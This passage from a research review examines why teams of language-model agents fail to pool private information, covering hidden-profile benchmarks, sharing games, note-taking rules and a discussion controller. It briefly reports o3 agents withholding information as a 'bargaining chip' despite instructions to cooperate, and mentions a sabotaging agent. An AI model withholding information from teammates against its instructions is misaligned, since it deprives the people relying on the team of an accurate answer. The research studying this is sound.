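GPT-4.1's high score with all the facts and its low score before discussion are partly due to these filters, so other models offer a fairer test of the gap between the two. The filters also don't check whether every private fact is necessary, so a team may be able to solve some tasks after hearing only part of the evidence. The three evacuation tasks would have failed the first filter, since GPT-4.1 was right only 73.3% of the time on them when it had every fact.

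If a test uses only tasks that one fully informed agent can solve, discussion also has little to add beyond the missing facts. In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) generated a separate set of travel-planning tasks on which the usual result reversed. Averaged over 12 models, teams with divided facts chose correctly 49.8% of the time after an ordinary discussion, compared with 36.6% for agents that had all the facts and did not talk. Those tasks were hard even for agents with all the facts, so discussion could help agents reason as well as pool facts. How far a team falls short of a fully informed agent therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

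### Fifteen models and 24 groups of people

Li and colleagues found that, across the 15 models, agents were right 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts from the start.

Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro did best, with 67.1% accuracy after discussion. It was right about 22% of the time before discussion and 98% of the time with all the facts, so discussion closed roughly three fifths of the gap. Two smaller Gemini models, Flash and Flash-Lite, reached 55.0% and 39.4%. Discussion did not improve GPT-5-nano's accuracy, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning finished 75 percentage points below its score with full information.

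Models that did the tasks well on their own did not reliably do them well in a team. The GPT-5 models did better than GPT-4.1-mini when they had every fact, but hardly better when the facts were divided. In the transcripts, agents in the strongest teams pointed out when a fact was new to them and asked what else was missing, while agents in weaker teams tended to endorse a destination before the private facts had come up.

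To compare agents with people, Li and colleagues recruited 96 participants in 24 groups of four, who discussed one of the three evacuation tasks by text chat for 15 minutes.

| | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 26.0 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 22.5 points |

People ended up ahead of the agents, but discussion helped them only slightly more than it helped the agents. Much of the gap existed at the start, when one person in eight already favoured the right place and could argue for it. With only eight human groups per task, the table is weak evidence that people pool facts better than GPT-4.1 does.

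In the 2025 version, Li and colleagues also tested teams whose members all had every fact before they talked. On that version's evacuation tasks, single GPT-4.1 agents with all the facts were right 43.3% of the time, and discussion among such agents raised this to 68.9%. Teams with divided facts reached 20.0%. Dividing the facts therefore seems to lower accuracy by about 23 points when the baseline is a single fully informed agent, but the drop is 49 points when the baseline is a fully informed team that can also talk.

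### More rounds and more agents

Li and colleagues then changed one condition at a time to see what the failure depends on. Unless noted otherwise, these experiments used GPT-4.1 and the three evacuation tasks, so the results may not hold for other models or for the benchmark's other tasks.

Longer discussions helped only up to a point. GPT-4.1 scored 10.8% after five rounds, 20.0% after ten, 23.3% after 15 and 13.3% after 20. Li and colleagues suggest that long discussions entrench the wrong answer. The drop could be chance, since the standard errors are about seven points at 15 rounds and three at 20, but the scores don't suggest that agents would eventually share all their information if they talked for longer.

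More rounds alone should have been enough to improve the results. In the North Hill task, each agent holds ten facts, including the two about the villagers. If each agent recited one of its facts at random in every round, the chance that all four private facts had come up would rise from 3% after five rounds to 40% after 15 and 60% after 20. Real agents have less reason to keep reciting facts once they think the matter is settled.

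Discussion also helped larger teams less than smaller ones. The original set had no tasks for more than four agents, so Li and colleagues generated five tasks for each larger team size.

| Agents | Tasks | Right before discussion | Right after discussion | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 16.7% | 51.4% | 34.8 |
| 4 | 58 | 7.2% | 32.1% | 25.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 11.6% | 18.0% | 6.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 8.7% | 28.3% | 19.7 |
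| 7 | 5 | 1.7% | 2.3% | 0.6 |

Part of this decline follows from the design, because every extra agent brings another private fact that the team needs. If each fact had an 80% chance of being shared regardless of team size, three agents would share all their private facts 51% of the time and seven agents 21% of the time. The seven-agent teams did much worse than that. But there were only five tasks per team size, and six-agent teams did better than five-agent teams, so the table supports only the broad conclusion that adding agents with facts of their own does not make a team more likely to find the answer.

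### One dissenter

Li and colleagues tested with five models whether an agent told to disagree could stop a team from settling on an answer too early. The table shows the share of agents that chose the correct answer after discussion for four of those models.

| Model | No dissenters | One of four | Two of four | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 23.3% | 49.2% | 34.2% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 33.3% | 36.1% | 55.6% | 58.3% |
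| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 27.8% | 36.1% | 25.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 88.9% | 30.6% | 36.1% | 27.8% |

Adding one dissenter doubled GPT-4.1's score but sharply lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's. Flash already found the right destination nearly every time, so a dissenter that opposed whatever the other agents said was mostly opposing correct answers. The fifth model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, scored 66.7% with no dissenters, 77.8% with three and 50.0% with four.

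Some of the apparent benefit may come from the scoring. Each evacuation task has three options, so agents that disagree at random would be right a third of the time. Many of the scores with two or more dissenters are close to a third. In a related test, GPT-4.1 agents prompted to be very conflictual gave the right answer 25.8% of the time, but no team had a correct majority. GPT-4.1 scored 49.2% with a single dissenter, which is harder to attribute to chance. Even so, assigned dissent is no more dependable here than it was in human groups.

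### Asking for facts and forcing them out

Changes that dealt directly with disclosure made the largest differences. All of these scores are for GPT-4.1 on the three evacuation tasks, and the last two come from an earlier round of experiments.

| Change | Right after discussion |
|---|---|
| None | 23.3% |
| Prompt to reason step by step | 22.2% |
| Prompt to be very cooperative | 24.2% |
| Telling agents that their facts differ | 36.7% |
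| Asking agents to share everything they know | 46.7% |
| Forcing disclosure | 96.7% |
| Adding a secretary | 10.0% |

Encouraging the agents to cooperate or reason carefully made no difference. Telling them that their facts differed helped, which suggests that some of the failure came from the designers' choice not to tell them. But most teams still got the answer wrong, so that omission can't be the whole explanation.

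Results differed by 50 points between asking agents to disclose what they knew and forcing them to. Agents who were asked still had to put their facts into ordinary messages, whereas under forced disclosure a program attached everything an agent knew to its first message, whatever the agent chose to write.

The instruction to write only one or two sentences probably explains some of the difference. The program copies every fact in full, but an agent can't fit ten facts into two sentences. Even when asked to share everything, it has to choose which facts to include, and it doesn't know which one is private. It may also weaken a fact by shortening it, for example by writing that the tunnel "may have problems".

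Timing may matter too, because a fact that an agent volunteers in the sixth round reaches colleagues who have already recommended a town, whereas forced disclosure brings out all the facts before the discussion can settle. The four lists also show that some facts appear on every list and others on only one, which nobody had told the agents. Repeating the request without the length limit would show how much of the gap comes from brevity alone.

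After each round, an extra agent called the secretary summarized what the others had disclosed. It could not draw out new facts, so GPT-4.1's low score with a secretary is what one would expect if the agents had never shared the crucial ones.

### A second run on 18 tasks

For the final version, Li and colleagues repeated the last two tests on 18 tasks (the three evacuation tasks and 15 drawn at random) and added a second model.

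| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Forced disclosure | 92.6% | 98.2% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |

The scores for ordinary discussion are oddly low. GPT-4.1's 23.3% on the three evacuation tasks is enough to bring its average across all 18 tasks to 3.9%, so the team must have failed the other 15 almost every time. On the full benchmark, GPT-4.1 was right about a third of the time and Gemini-2.5-Flash 55.0% of the time. A chance selection of harder tasks probably doesn't explain the low scores. The baseline discussions may have been shorter or otherwise different.

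Forced disclosure would still be a large improvement over a baseline of one third. The secretary's apparent benefit to GPT-4.1 would disappear, because 24.1% is below the model's usual score. Gemini-2.5-Flash would still show a gain, but of closer to 16 points than 54. The same doubt applies to a structured discussion that Li and colleagues compared with this baseline, and to any other design judged against it.

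### Scores since the first results

The 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones. In August 2026, Babu and colleagues published new baselines for 15 open-weight models on the same 65 tasks, to compare with their own system, which directs the discussion. Their agents also spoke in a fixed order. The table uses the share of individual votes that were right, the measure Li and colleagues used.

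| Model | Before discussion | After discussion | All facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.8% | 47.4% | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18.5% | 39.5% | 88.1% |
| Mistral-24B | 17.0% | 48.5% | 85.9% |
| Phi-4 | 15.0% | 22.1% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.6% | 17.5% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.5% | 12.4% | 40.6% |

Only the two DeepSeek models are from 2026. The larger one is almost always right when it has all the facts, but it loses about half of that accuracy when the facts are divided. Measured by team decisions instead of individual votes, its accuracy is 95.4% with full information and 43.1% after discussion. Individual ability again predicts teamwork poorly. Mistral-24B and Phi-4 do about equally well alone, but Mistral's teams are right more than twice as often.

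The same models can score very differently under different rules. In October, *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported HiddenBench scores for three small models before and after training them to collaborate. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 64.2% and Qwen3-4B 64.6%, several times their scores in Babu and colleagues' discussions.

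Better discussion cannot be the only reason for the higher score, because Qwen3-4B did better in Chen and colleagues' teams than it did in the other study even when given every fact. The two research groups must have run the model differently. Qwen3 models can write out their reasoning before answering or skip it, and a difference in that setting could have this effect. A HiddenBench score is therefore of little use for judging a model unless it is reported with the instructions, the number of rounds and the reasoning settings.

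Neither study tested the strongest closed models of 2026 in ordinary discussion, so it isn't known whether the gap persists in those models. Such a test would also have to rule out prior exposure to the tasks. Li and colleagues posted theirs online in 2025, so newer models may have been trained on both the tasks and the answers.

### Is disclosure the bottleneck?

Li and colleagues conclude that agents fail to share facts but can reason well enough once they have them. Their main evidence is forced disclosure, which shows that the two models can use all the facts when they get them early, complete and in the original wording. Agents still might not use the same facts if they came up one at a time, halfway through a discussion that already leaned towards East Town. Human groups also did much better when they exchanged facts before preferences, so part of the improvement from forced disclosure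 may come from preventing premature consensus.

The secretary's results suggest that Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4.1 teams fail for different reasons. A summary of what agents have said contains no new private facts. If it helped Flash's teams, they must often have had the necessary facts in the conversation and failed to use them, unless reading the summary prompted someone to supply what was missing. GPT-4.1's teams seem to have had less in the conversation worth summarizing, so "agents fail to disclose" may describe GPT-4.1 better than Flash.

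Chen and colleagues measured disclosure itself, as the share of private facts that came up at any point in the discussion.

| Model, before training | Private facts disclosed | HiddenBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.5% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 24.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9.9% | 33.9% |

Disclosure does not appear to be the only obstacle, because Qwen3-8B disclosed about three times as much as Qwen3-4B but did not score far higher. The figures for Qwen3-4B are also hard to reconcile with tasks that need every private fact. Its agents disclosed 24.5% of those facts on average, so they can have disclosed all of them in at most about a quarter of discussions. Yet its teams succeeded in nearly two thirds, so in roughly 40% of discussions or more they found the answer while some private fact remained unsaid.

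This could mean that many of the tasks include private facts the team doesn't need, which the filters would not have caught. The models may also have been right before discussion more often than in other studies. Or the measure may have missed facts that agents paraphrased or hinted at, in which case Qwen3-4B disclosed more than the table shows. Training raised both disclosure and accuracy in all three models, but it also rewarded using received facts, so the training results can't separate the two steps either.

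Qwen3-8B's agents stated 61.1% of their private facts in their first messages, and all the later rounds added only about seven percentage points. A sharper test of the bottleneck would let the agents talk until they agreed on a wrong option, then add the unstated facts to the chat and see whether they switch options.

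## Which step fails: disclosing, selecting or using information

A team can score low on HiddenBench because nobody stated the crucial fact, someone sent a different fact instead, or the others misread what they received, and the score doesn't distinguish these causes. In 2026 several research groups built tasks that help separate them. In some tasks a program takes over one of the steps, and in others the researchers record which facts arrived.

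### When helping costs nothing

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, designed a setting where agents have almost no reason to withhold information. Ten copies of a model play colleagues in a company for 20 rounds. They hold different parts of a set of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget. Each agent always has two tasks, and each task needs four particular pieces. A public directory lists who holds what. Requests and replies are free and unlimited, and an agent keeps a copy of any piece it sends. The instructions tell every agent to cooperate and to maximise the company's total revenue. An agent earns revenue only by submitting its own tasks, so sending a piece doesn't change the sender's own revenue.

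The best policy is to ask for every missing piece of information, send whatever others ask for, and submit each task as soon as it is complete. An agent that asks in one round can submit in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

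The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one condition, a program sent all the requests, and the agents only had to reply and submit. In the other, a program answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the 204 that the best policy completed. The last two columns show two remedies that the researchers tested separately.

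| Model | Ordinary play | Requests automated | Replies automated | Explicit protocol | Bonus for sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | 31% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | 63% | 60% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | 77% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | 82% | 67% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | 37% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | 69% | 62% |
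| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | 81% | 80% |

The first three models did almost perfectly when replies were guaranteed, so they could ask and submit, but they did badly when the replies were up to them. Gemini-2.5-Flash answered requests readily but asked for too little. So a private fact can stay unsaid because its holder withholds it or because the agent that needs it never asks.

The agents also wrote private thoughts before acting. Yadav and colleagues searched these for language about withholding or bargaining and found it in 39% of o3's thoughts, but in none of Claude Sonnet 4's or Gemini-2.5-Pro's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece of information "will be a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market.

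Unwillingness is a less convincing explanation for o3-mini. Only 0.1% of its thoughts contained such language. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the program took over its requests, which should have made the work easier. Withholding information from others doesn't explain why its agents also submitted only 61% of the tasks for which they had every piece, compared with 95% in ordinary play. The program asked every listed holder for every missing piece in every round, and these requests may have distracted the agents. The condition therefore doesn't isolate willingness as cleanly as the researchers intended.

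The protocol spelled out the best policy in three rules. The bonus paid an agent $1,000 for each piece it shared, a tenth of the value of a task. Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that struggle to carry out the work, while small incentives help models that hold back. The result for o3 fits this, since its output nearly tripled with the bonus. But GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which they also class as uncooperative, gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. One of the protocol's rules is to send what others ask for, so it addresses both problems.

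These agents could also look up who lacked which piece, which agents in a hidden profile usually can't do.

### What two honest probabilities leave out

A willing agent still has to decide what to send. It can save space by sending a conclusion, such as a probability, instead of the evidence behind it. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, show how much information this can lose. In their example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the company delivered. Both types are equally likely and the two choices are independent, so each agent should estimate a 50% chance of a match, whatever it sees. Neither learns anything from the other's estimate, but they could work out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types.

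Chu and Shen call the information that disappears in this way the reporting loss. They measure it with logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Better forecasts have lower logarithmic loss.

reporting loss = (lowest expected loss given honest probabilities) − (lowest expected loss given all the facts)

In the connector example, the best forecast from two 50% estimates is 50%, which has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The best forecast from the facts has a loss of zero, so the reporting loss is about 0.69. The definition assumes that every agent calculates its own probability perfectly, so it measures only the loss caused by the reporting format, not by agents' mistakes.

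In the cascade model, by contrast, people who stated their probabilities lost nothing. That worked because each person's signal was separate evidence about the same question. Chu and Shen's monitoring task has this structure too. Three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time about whether a machine is faulty, and all three see the same inspection. With n agents, someone who knows only their odds can recover the answer that all the evidence supports:

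joint odds = (product of the agents' odds) ÷ (odds from the shared evidence alone)^(n − 1)

Suppose the inspection is right 75% of the time and indicates a fault, which gives odds of 3 to 1 for a fault. One agent's sensor agrees, which raises that agent's odds to 7 to 1. The other two agents' sensors disagree, which lowers their odds to 9 to 7 each. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives a 92% chance of a fault, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing the combined odds by 3² removes the two extra counts and gives the correct chance, 56%.

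No such correction works for the connectors, because each fact matters only in combination with the other. Chu and Shen tested this with a longer version in which an order and a product each had a connector type, a capacity and a temperature rating. They used three open-weight models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family. With corrected probabilities, each model's team was right in 44 of 60 cases. When a program forwarded the specifications instead, a reader running on the same model was right in all 60. The Qwen agents had reported exactly the right probabilities, so the loss came from sending probabilities instead of specifications. Of the 64 combinations of order and product, 46 are incompatible, so a team that always answered "incompatible" would have scored about as well as the teams that pooled their probabilities.

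In another task, the researchers varied the theoretical reporting loss across nine settings. For the larger Qwen model, the actual penalty for sending probabilities stayed within 0.02 of the prediction.

### Asking before answering

An agent that sends facts may have too many to fit in one message. In Chu and Shen's lookup task, one agent holds a repair manual that lists 16 or 64 error codes and whether the machine needs service for each. The other agent knows which code has appeared. A final reader gets both agents' messages, which together can't exceed 64 tokens.

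The holder of the manual doesn't know which row matters, so in the first version a program sent as many rows as would fit, usually seven. The row the reader needed arrived in only 29 of 100 cases, but the reader was right in 74, many of them by guessing. When the other agent named the code first, the holder could send one row, and the reader was right in all 100 cases. This result was the same for both Qwen models.

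The advantage arises because the holder can send much less once it knows the question. A holder that doesn't know the code must generally send all 64 yes-or-no entries, which takes 64 bits. Telling it which of the 64 codes is needed takes six bits, and its reply takes one.

Agents that had to choose rows without knowing the question did worse than the program, with 66 and 69 correct answers. Their prompts included guidance to send at most five rows, and the smaller Qwen model sent fewer than three on average. A cautious length limit can cause failures like this even when agents are willing and able to share information. In the compatibility task, the first speaker had three relevant facts that would have fitted in its message, but the guidance allowed only two. The order's temperature requirement was missing from most transcripts. Every mistake in these discussions followed the omission of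 a needed fact, and the same models answered correctly when they had all the facts.

Asking first isn't always worthwhile. When a program compressed the whole manual into a short code that fitted within the limit, the reader did just as well without a question. Because asking took three model calls instead of one, it used about 2.6 times as much computation with the larger Qwen model, even though it delivered fewer than half as many tokens. It also works only if the agent asks. The Gemma model failed to pass on the error code in 32 of 50 exchanges, and it did no better when it was supposed to ask first than when the program sent what would fit.

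### Large teams with data to combine

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can calculate with information that is spread among them. Its 30 tasks resemble programming exercises, such as finding the largest number in a dataset or sorting a list. Each agent gets an equal share of the data and has to submit the full answer. The researchers ran each task with three open-weight models, six team sizes and three ways of communicating (direct messages, broadcasts and shared files), for 1,620 runs in total. The table shows the share of agents with the right answer for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models.

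| Type of task | 2 agents | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining separate results, such as the largest number | 85% | 69% | 38% | 41% |
| Exchanging data with neighbours, such as running totals | 62% | 28% | 17% | 14% |
| Reorganising everyone's data, such as sorting | 36% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues describe a "communication-reasoning gap", in which agents actively exchange information but fail to combine it. The agents did sometimes organise themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, for example, nearly all of them sent their results to a single agent without being told to.

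The researchers' classification of about 300 runs only partly supports their conclusion. Around half of these runs succeeded. The most common fault, found in 37% of the runs, was that an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. One agent had contacted only 28 of 100. This is a failure to gather information and resembles premature consensus more than bad reasoning. In 30% of the runs the agents submitted different answers, and in 29% they had all the data but miscalculated. A run could have more than one of these faults. Only the miscalculations are clearly a failure to use information.

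Liu and colleagues also cite partial credit as evidence that the agents had almost everything they needed. On the simplest tasks, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% when near misses counted and 62% when they didn't. But an agent that is missing some of the data can also come close to the right total, so near misses don't show which step failed.

Agents also sent fewer messages to each teammate as teams grew. DeepSeek-V3.1 agents sent 2.8 messages per sender-recipient pair in teams of two and 0.14 in teams of 100. The lower rate may still be enough, because one agent could collect results from the other 99 and send each of them an answer with only 0.02 messages per pair. On the hardest tasks, however, a central agent had to process everyone's data, and teams in which such a leader emerged did worse.

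### Experts who get averaged away

Some information is harder to pass on than a number. An expert may have good reasons for dozens of related judgements, and teammates have to decide how far to trust the expert. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of four agents that ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. One agent had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. A team's error was the sum of the distances between its rank for each item and the correct rank.

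After four rounds of discussion, teams made errors 79% larger than the expert working alone when they didn't know who the expert was, and 82% larger when they did. In a similar exercise about surviving at sea, the figures were 56% and 59%. Pappu and colleagues contrast these results with earlier research in which human teams matched their expert once they knew who it was.

The transcripts suggest that agents treated the expert's view as one opinion among several. In one discussion, the expert explained that the crew didn't need a portable heater because they would be on the sunlit side of the moon in heated spacesuits. A teammate acknowledged the point, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Averaging makes sense when several people make independent mistakes, but not when one of them knows the right answer. If an expert correctly ranks an item 13th and everyone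 else ranks it fifth, a compromise at ninth adds four points of error.

In the moon exercise, teams that compromised more fell further behind their expert (r = 0.55), while teams that deferred more stayed closer (r = −0.44). Larger teams also did worse relative to their expert. The correlations can't show that compromise caused the errors. Some of the failure may be in disclosure, because an expert that spends four rounds arguing about a heater may never give its reasons for the other 14 items. Compromise also seemed to protect teams when one agent tried to sabotage the ranking, because it diluted that agent's views too.

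These exercises used Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, two small models from 2024. Pappu and colleagues also tested teams of stronger and more varied models on benchmark questions. Teams that weren't told who the expert was did up to 41% worse than an ideal team that is right whenever any member is, though the researchers' summary says losses were this large even when teams knew. When teams knew which agent was strongest on each question, they beat their best single member on four of five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, they scored 36%, compared with 29% for their best member and 47.5% for the ideal team. A real team couldn't be given this information, because it depends on knowing which agents answered correctly.

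### What the notes leave out

In many systems the agent that makes the final decision reads only a short record of the discussion, so facts have to be selected a second time for that record. Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) tested rules for this selection in *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*. They scripted discussions in which the agents stated every fact, so disclosure couldn't fail. A rule then chose which facts to keep in the notes, and a separate copy of the model made the decision from those notes alone.

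Since a hidden profile depends on private facts, one rule is to keep the facts that the fewest agents mentioned. This worked very well on HiddenBench, where the private facts are always the helpful ones. To test the rule when they aren't, Imel and colleagues wrote a new set of 60 decisions called CrossProfile. Each decision has five facts that favour the right option, three that favour a rival and four that are irrelevant. The researchers made each of these three groups of facts either shared or private, which gives eight versions of every decision. The table shows the accuracy of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B.

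| What the notes contain | HiddenBench | CrossProfile |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that the fewest agents stated | 88% | 64% |
| Facts chosen at random | 42% | 65% |
| Facts mentioned first | 22% | 61% |
| A written summary | 51% | 72% |
| Every fact, with no length limit | about 70% | 73% |

Once private facts could be misleading or irrelevant, favouring them was no better than choosing at random. Keeping the facts that bear on the decision did better on average, at 73%. But in the classic hidden profile, where the shared facts point to the wrong option, this rule scored 20 to 32 points lower than favouring rare facts. A relevant fact can still mislead. For example, a supplier may have passed every electrical safety inspection but taken nine days to answer urgent repair calls. Notes that keep only one of these facts are accurate but may lead to the wrong choice.

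The notes also recorded which agents had held each fact, and the deciding model gave more weight to facts with more names attached. In the classic hidden profile, removing or shuffling the names raised accuracy by 13 to 24 points. Several names would be useful evidence if the agents had checked a fact independently, but here the researchers had given each of them the fact.

When the agents talked freely instead of following a script, no rule for keeping notes beat another. Keeping the full transcript led to worse decisions than keeping no notes. The evidence was already missing from the discussion, so no rule for selecting what to note could recover it.

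### A right answer from a wrong record

A team's notes may also outlast the decision they were written for. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Right Answers, Wrong States* whether a team that answers correctly also leaves an accurate record. They divided patient histories and disaster reports among agents, then planted plausible false evidence in one agent's private information and in the information all agents shared. Each team had to identify the unreliable agent, reconstruct the true facts and answer a multiple-choice question.

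Averaged over seven models and three sets of cases, the teams answered 64.7% of the questions correctly, but their records scored only 43.1% for keeping true facts and leaving out false ones. They identified the unreliable agent 14.3% of the time. A team can answer correctly despite errors in its record if the question doesn't depend on them. For example, a disaster-response team might correctly answer a question about the north side of a city while its record contains a false report about the east side. When two models explained their medical answers, false facts appeared in 14% and 19% of the explanations for correct answers, compared with 61% and 72% of those for incorrect answers.

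To see whether these leftover errors matter, Wan and colleagues took 100 medical cases in which the team had answered correctly but false information remained in the record. They asked a model for a broader clinical plan based on that record. In 43 cases, the plan was inconsistent with one based on the true facts. Some of the inconsistency may be ordinary variation between two plans by the same model, but accuracy also generally rose as the researchers replaced false information in the record with true information.

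These tasks differ from an ordinary hidden profile, in which every fact is true, because they include planted evidence. In one comparison without it, GPT-4o agents had only true information. Dividing that information among them cut the score for the record from 88% to 58% in one set of medical cases, while accuracy on the question fell only from 94% to 88%. A benchmark that checks only the final answer would therefore miss most of the decline.

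### What moves the failure from one step to another

The HiddenBench tasks favour Li and colleagues' claim that agents reason well enough once they have the facts, because each task involves a few short facts in plain language and no calculation, and most had passed the filter for what GPT-4.1 could solve. Even on these tasks, a weaker model can misuse the facts when it has all of them. In Imel and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was right about 70% of the time with all the facts in its notes and 91% of the time with only the private ones, so the shared facts still misled it after disclosure was complete.

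The amount of information also matters. The clearest evidence comes from Chu and Shen's manual, which they could lengthen without changing anything else about the task. With 16 or 64 rows, the difficulty was selecting the right row, and the reader had no trouble using it once it arrived. With 1,024 rows, a program could still compress the whole manual into one message of about 250 tokens. Nothing was missing, so selection could not explain why the larger Qwen model misread the message in three of 25 cases. When the researchers gave the reader eight times as many tokens to reason with, it answered all 25 correctly. Some failures to use information may therefore come from a limit the developer set on reasoning.

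In Liu and colleagues' tasks, each additional agent brings its own share of the data, so larger teams also face a larger problem. They measured this by giving all the data to a single agent. These figures are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

| Type of task | Data for 2 agents: one agent / team | Data for 100 agents: one agent / team |
|---|---|---|
| Combining separate results | 97% / 82% | 20% / 10% |
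| Exchanging data with neighbours | 90% / 62% | 13% / 5% |
| Reorganising everyone's data | 80% / 41% | 10% / 0% |

A fully informed agent usually succeeds when there is little data, and most of the team's failures then come from dividing the work. With the most data, even a fully informed agent fails at least four times out of five, so perfect disclosure would help very little. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to coordination rather than task difficulty, but that explanation fits small teams much better than large ones.

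The need for calculation has a separate effect on accuracy. In teams of two, dividing the data reduced accuracy by about 15% from the single agent's level when the agents could work out partial results separately, and by about half when they had to reorganise all the data. In the first kind of task, each agent can reduce its data to one number without losing anything that matters. In the second, as with the connectors, an agent can't tell what its data means until it sees another agent's.

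Pappu and colleagues' results suggest that it also matters whether the private information consists of facts or expertise. In one version of their student-president task, each agent had private facts about a different candidate. Teams made errors 66% larger than the expert baseline when they didn't know who had studied which candidate, and 17% larger when they did. The standard error on the second figure was 18 points, so that gap could be zero. Human groups had also improved when they knew who knew what. In the moon exercise, by contrast, dividing NASA's reasons among the agents and telling them who had which barely changed the gap, which went from 113% to 110%. An agent can repeat a fact about a candidate in one sentence for the others to add to their count, but the others have to give up their own ranking to benefit from an expert's.

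The two exercises differ in other ways, and both used the same small models, so this contrast is suggestive at best. Comparisons between studies are weaker evidence because both the models and the tasks differ. The experiments with the longer manual and the larger datasets are better evidence because the same model succeeded with a small amount of information and failed with a large amount.

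## Designs that bring private information into view in AI teams

Forcing agents to disclose everything they know worked very well on HiddenBench tasks, but there must be room for all the facts and every agent must be allowed to see them. Other designs try to get agents to share the important facts in ordinary conversation. Some steer the discussion or train the agents, and others change what agents send or where they write it.

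### Steering the discussion

In August 2026, Babu and colleagues published Consilience, a system for bringing private facts into a discussion before the agents settle on an answer. After each message, a controller chooses what kind of contribution to ask for next, but it doesn't answer the question or supply any facts.

Each round begins with every agent privately stating how likely it thinks each option is. The system averages these beliefs and calculates six numbers.

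| Symbol | Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| H | Uncertainty | How close the average belief is to an even split between the options |
| D | Disagreement | How far the agents' beliefs are from the average |
| R | Redundancy | How much the last message repeats earlier ones |
| G | Evidence gain | How much new, relevant evidence the last message adds |
| C | Length | Thousands of words in the conversation so far |
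| P | Premature consensus | How strongly the team favours one option early on without new evidence |

A language model helps to estimate R and G, which run from 0 to 1. If the leading option has more than 70% of the average belief, G is below 0.3 and the discussion is still in its first few rounds, P equals the leading option's share multiplied by 1 − G. Otherwise, P is zero. For example, if option B has 80% of the average belief early in the discussion, after a message with a G of 0.1, P is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

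The system combines the six numbers into one score, using weights (α) that the researchers fixed in advance. A lower score is better.

J = α_H H + α_D D + α_R R − α_G G + α_C C + α_P P

The controller then proposes asking an agent to do one of four things: challenge the leading option, explain its disagreement with the others, give new evidence, or contribute a fact if it has said little. The first two requests go to the agent whose belief is furthest from the average, because it may have information the others lack. The last two go to the agent that has sent the fewest messages. The researchers tried four kinds of controller: a set of fixed rules, a small neural network, a language model, and a language model that could also end the discussion and call a vote.

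Before the conversation continues, the system tries out the proposed action and every alternative. In each trial, the chosen speaker writes a message, all the agents update their beliefs, and the system calculates J. The regret is the gap between J after the proposed action and the lowest J after any action. If the regret is below a threshold, the proposed message enters the real conversation; otherwise, the message with the lowest J does.

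### What the guarantee covers

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set a limit for a new one. The researchers run practice discussions, record the regret of the controller's proposal in each, and rank the n discussions that reach a given round. The threshold is the k-th smallest regret, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and α, which has nothing to do with the weights in J, is the failure rate they will accept. With 19 practice discussions and an α of 10%, k is 18. If the new discussion resembles the practice ones, its regret is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no higher than the 18th practice regret.

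This guarantee covers J, not whether the team's answer is correct. A team that hears some new facts and moves confidently to the wrong option can lower its J, because uncertainty and disagreement both fall. The guarantee also covers only one round at a time. If the rounds were independent, the chance that ten proposals in a row all stayed within their thresholds would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Replacing an action can also lead to later rounds unlike any in the practice discussions, and the guarantee then needs a further assumption. Babu and colleagues acknowledge all these limits.

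### What the controller adds

The table shows how often teams with each controller made the right decision on HiddenBench, averaged over 12 models.

| Controller | Without the conformal check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 82% | 83% |
| Language model | 80% | 80% |
| Language model that can call a vote | 80% | 80% |
| Small neural network | 76% | 77% |

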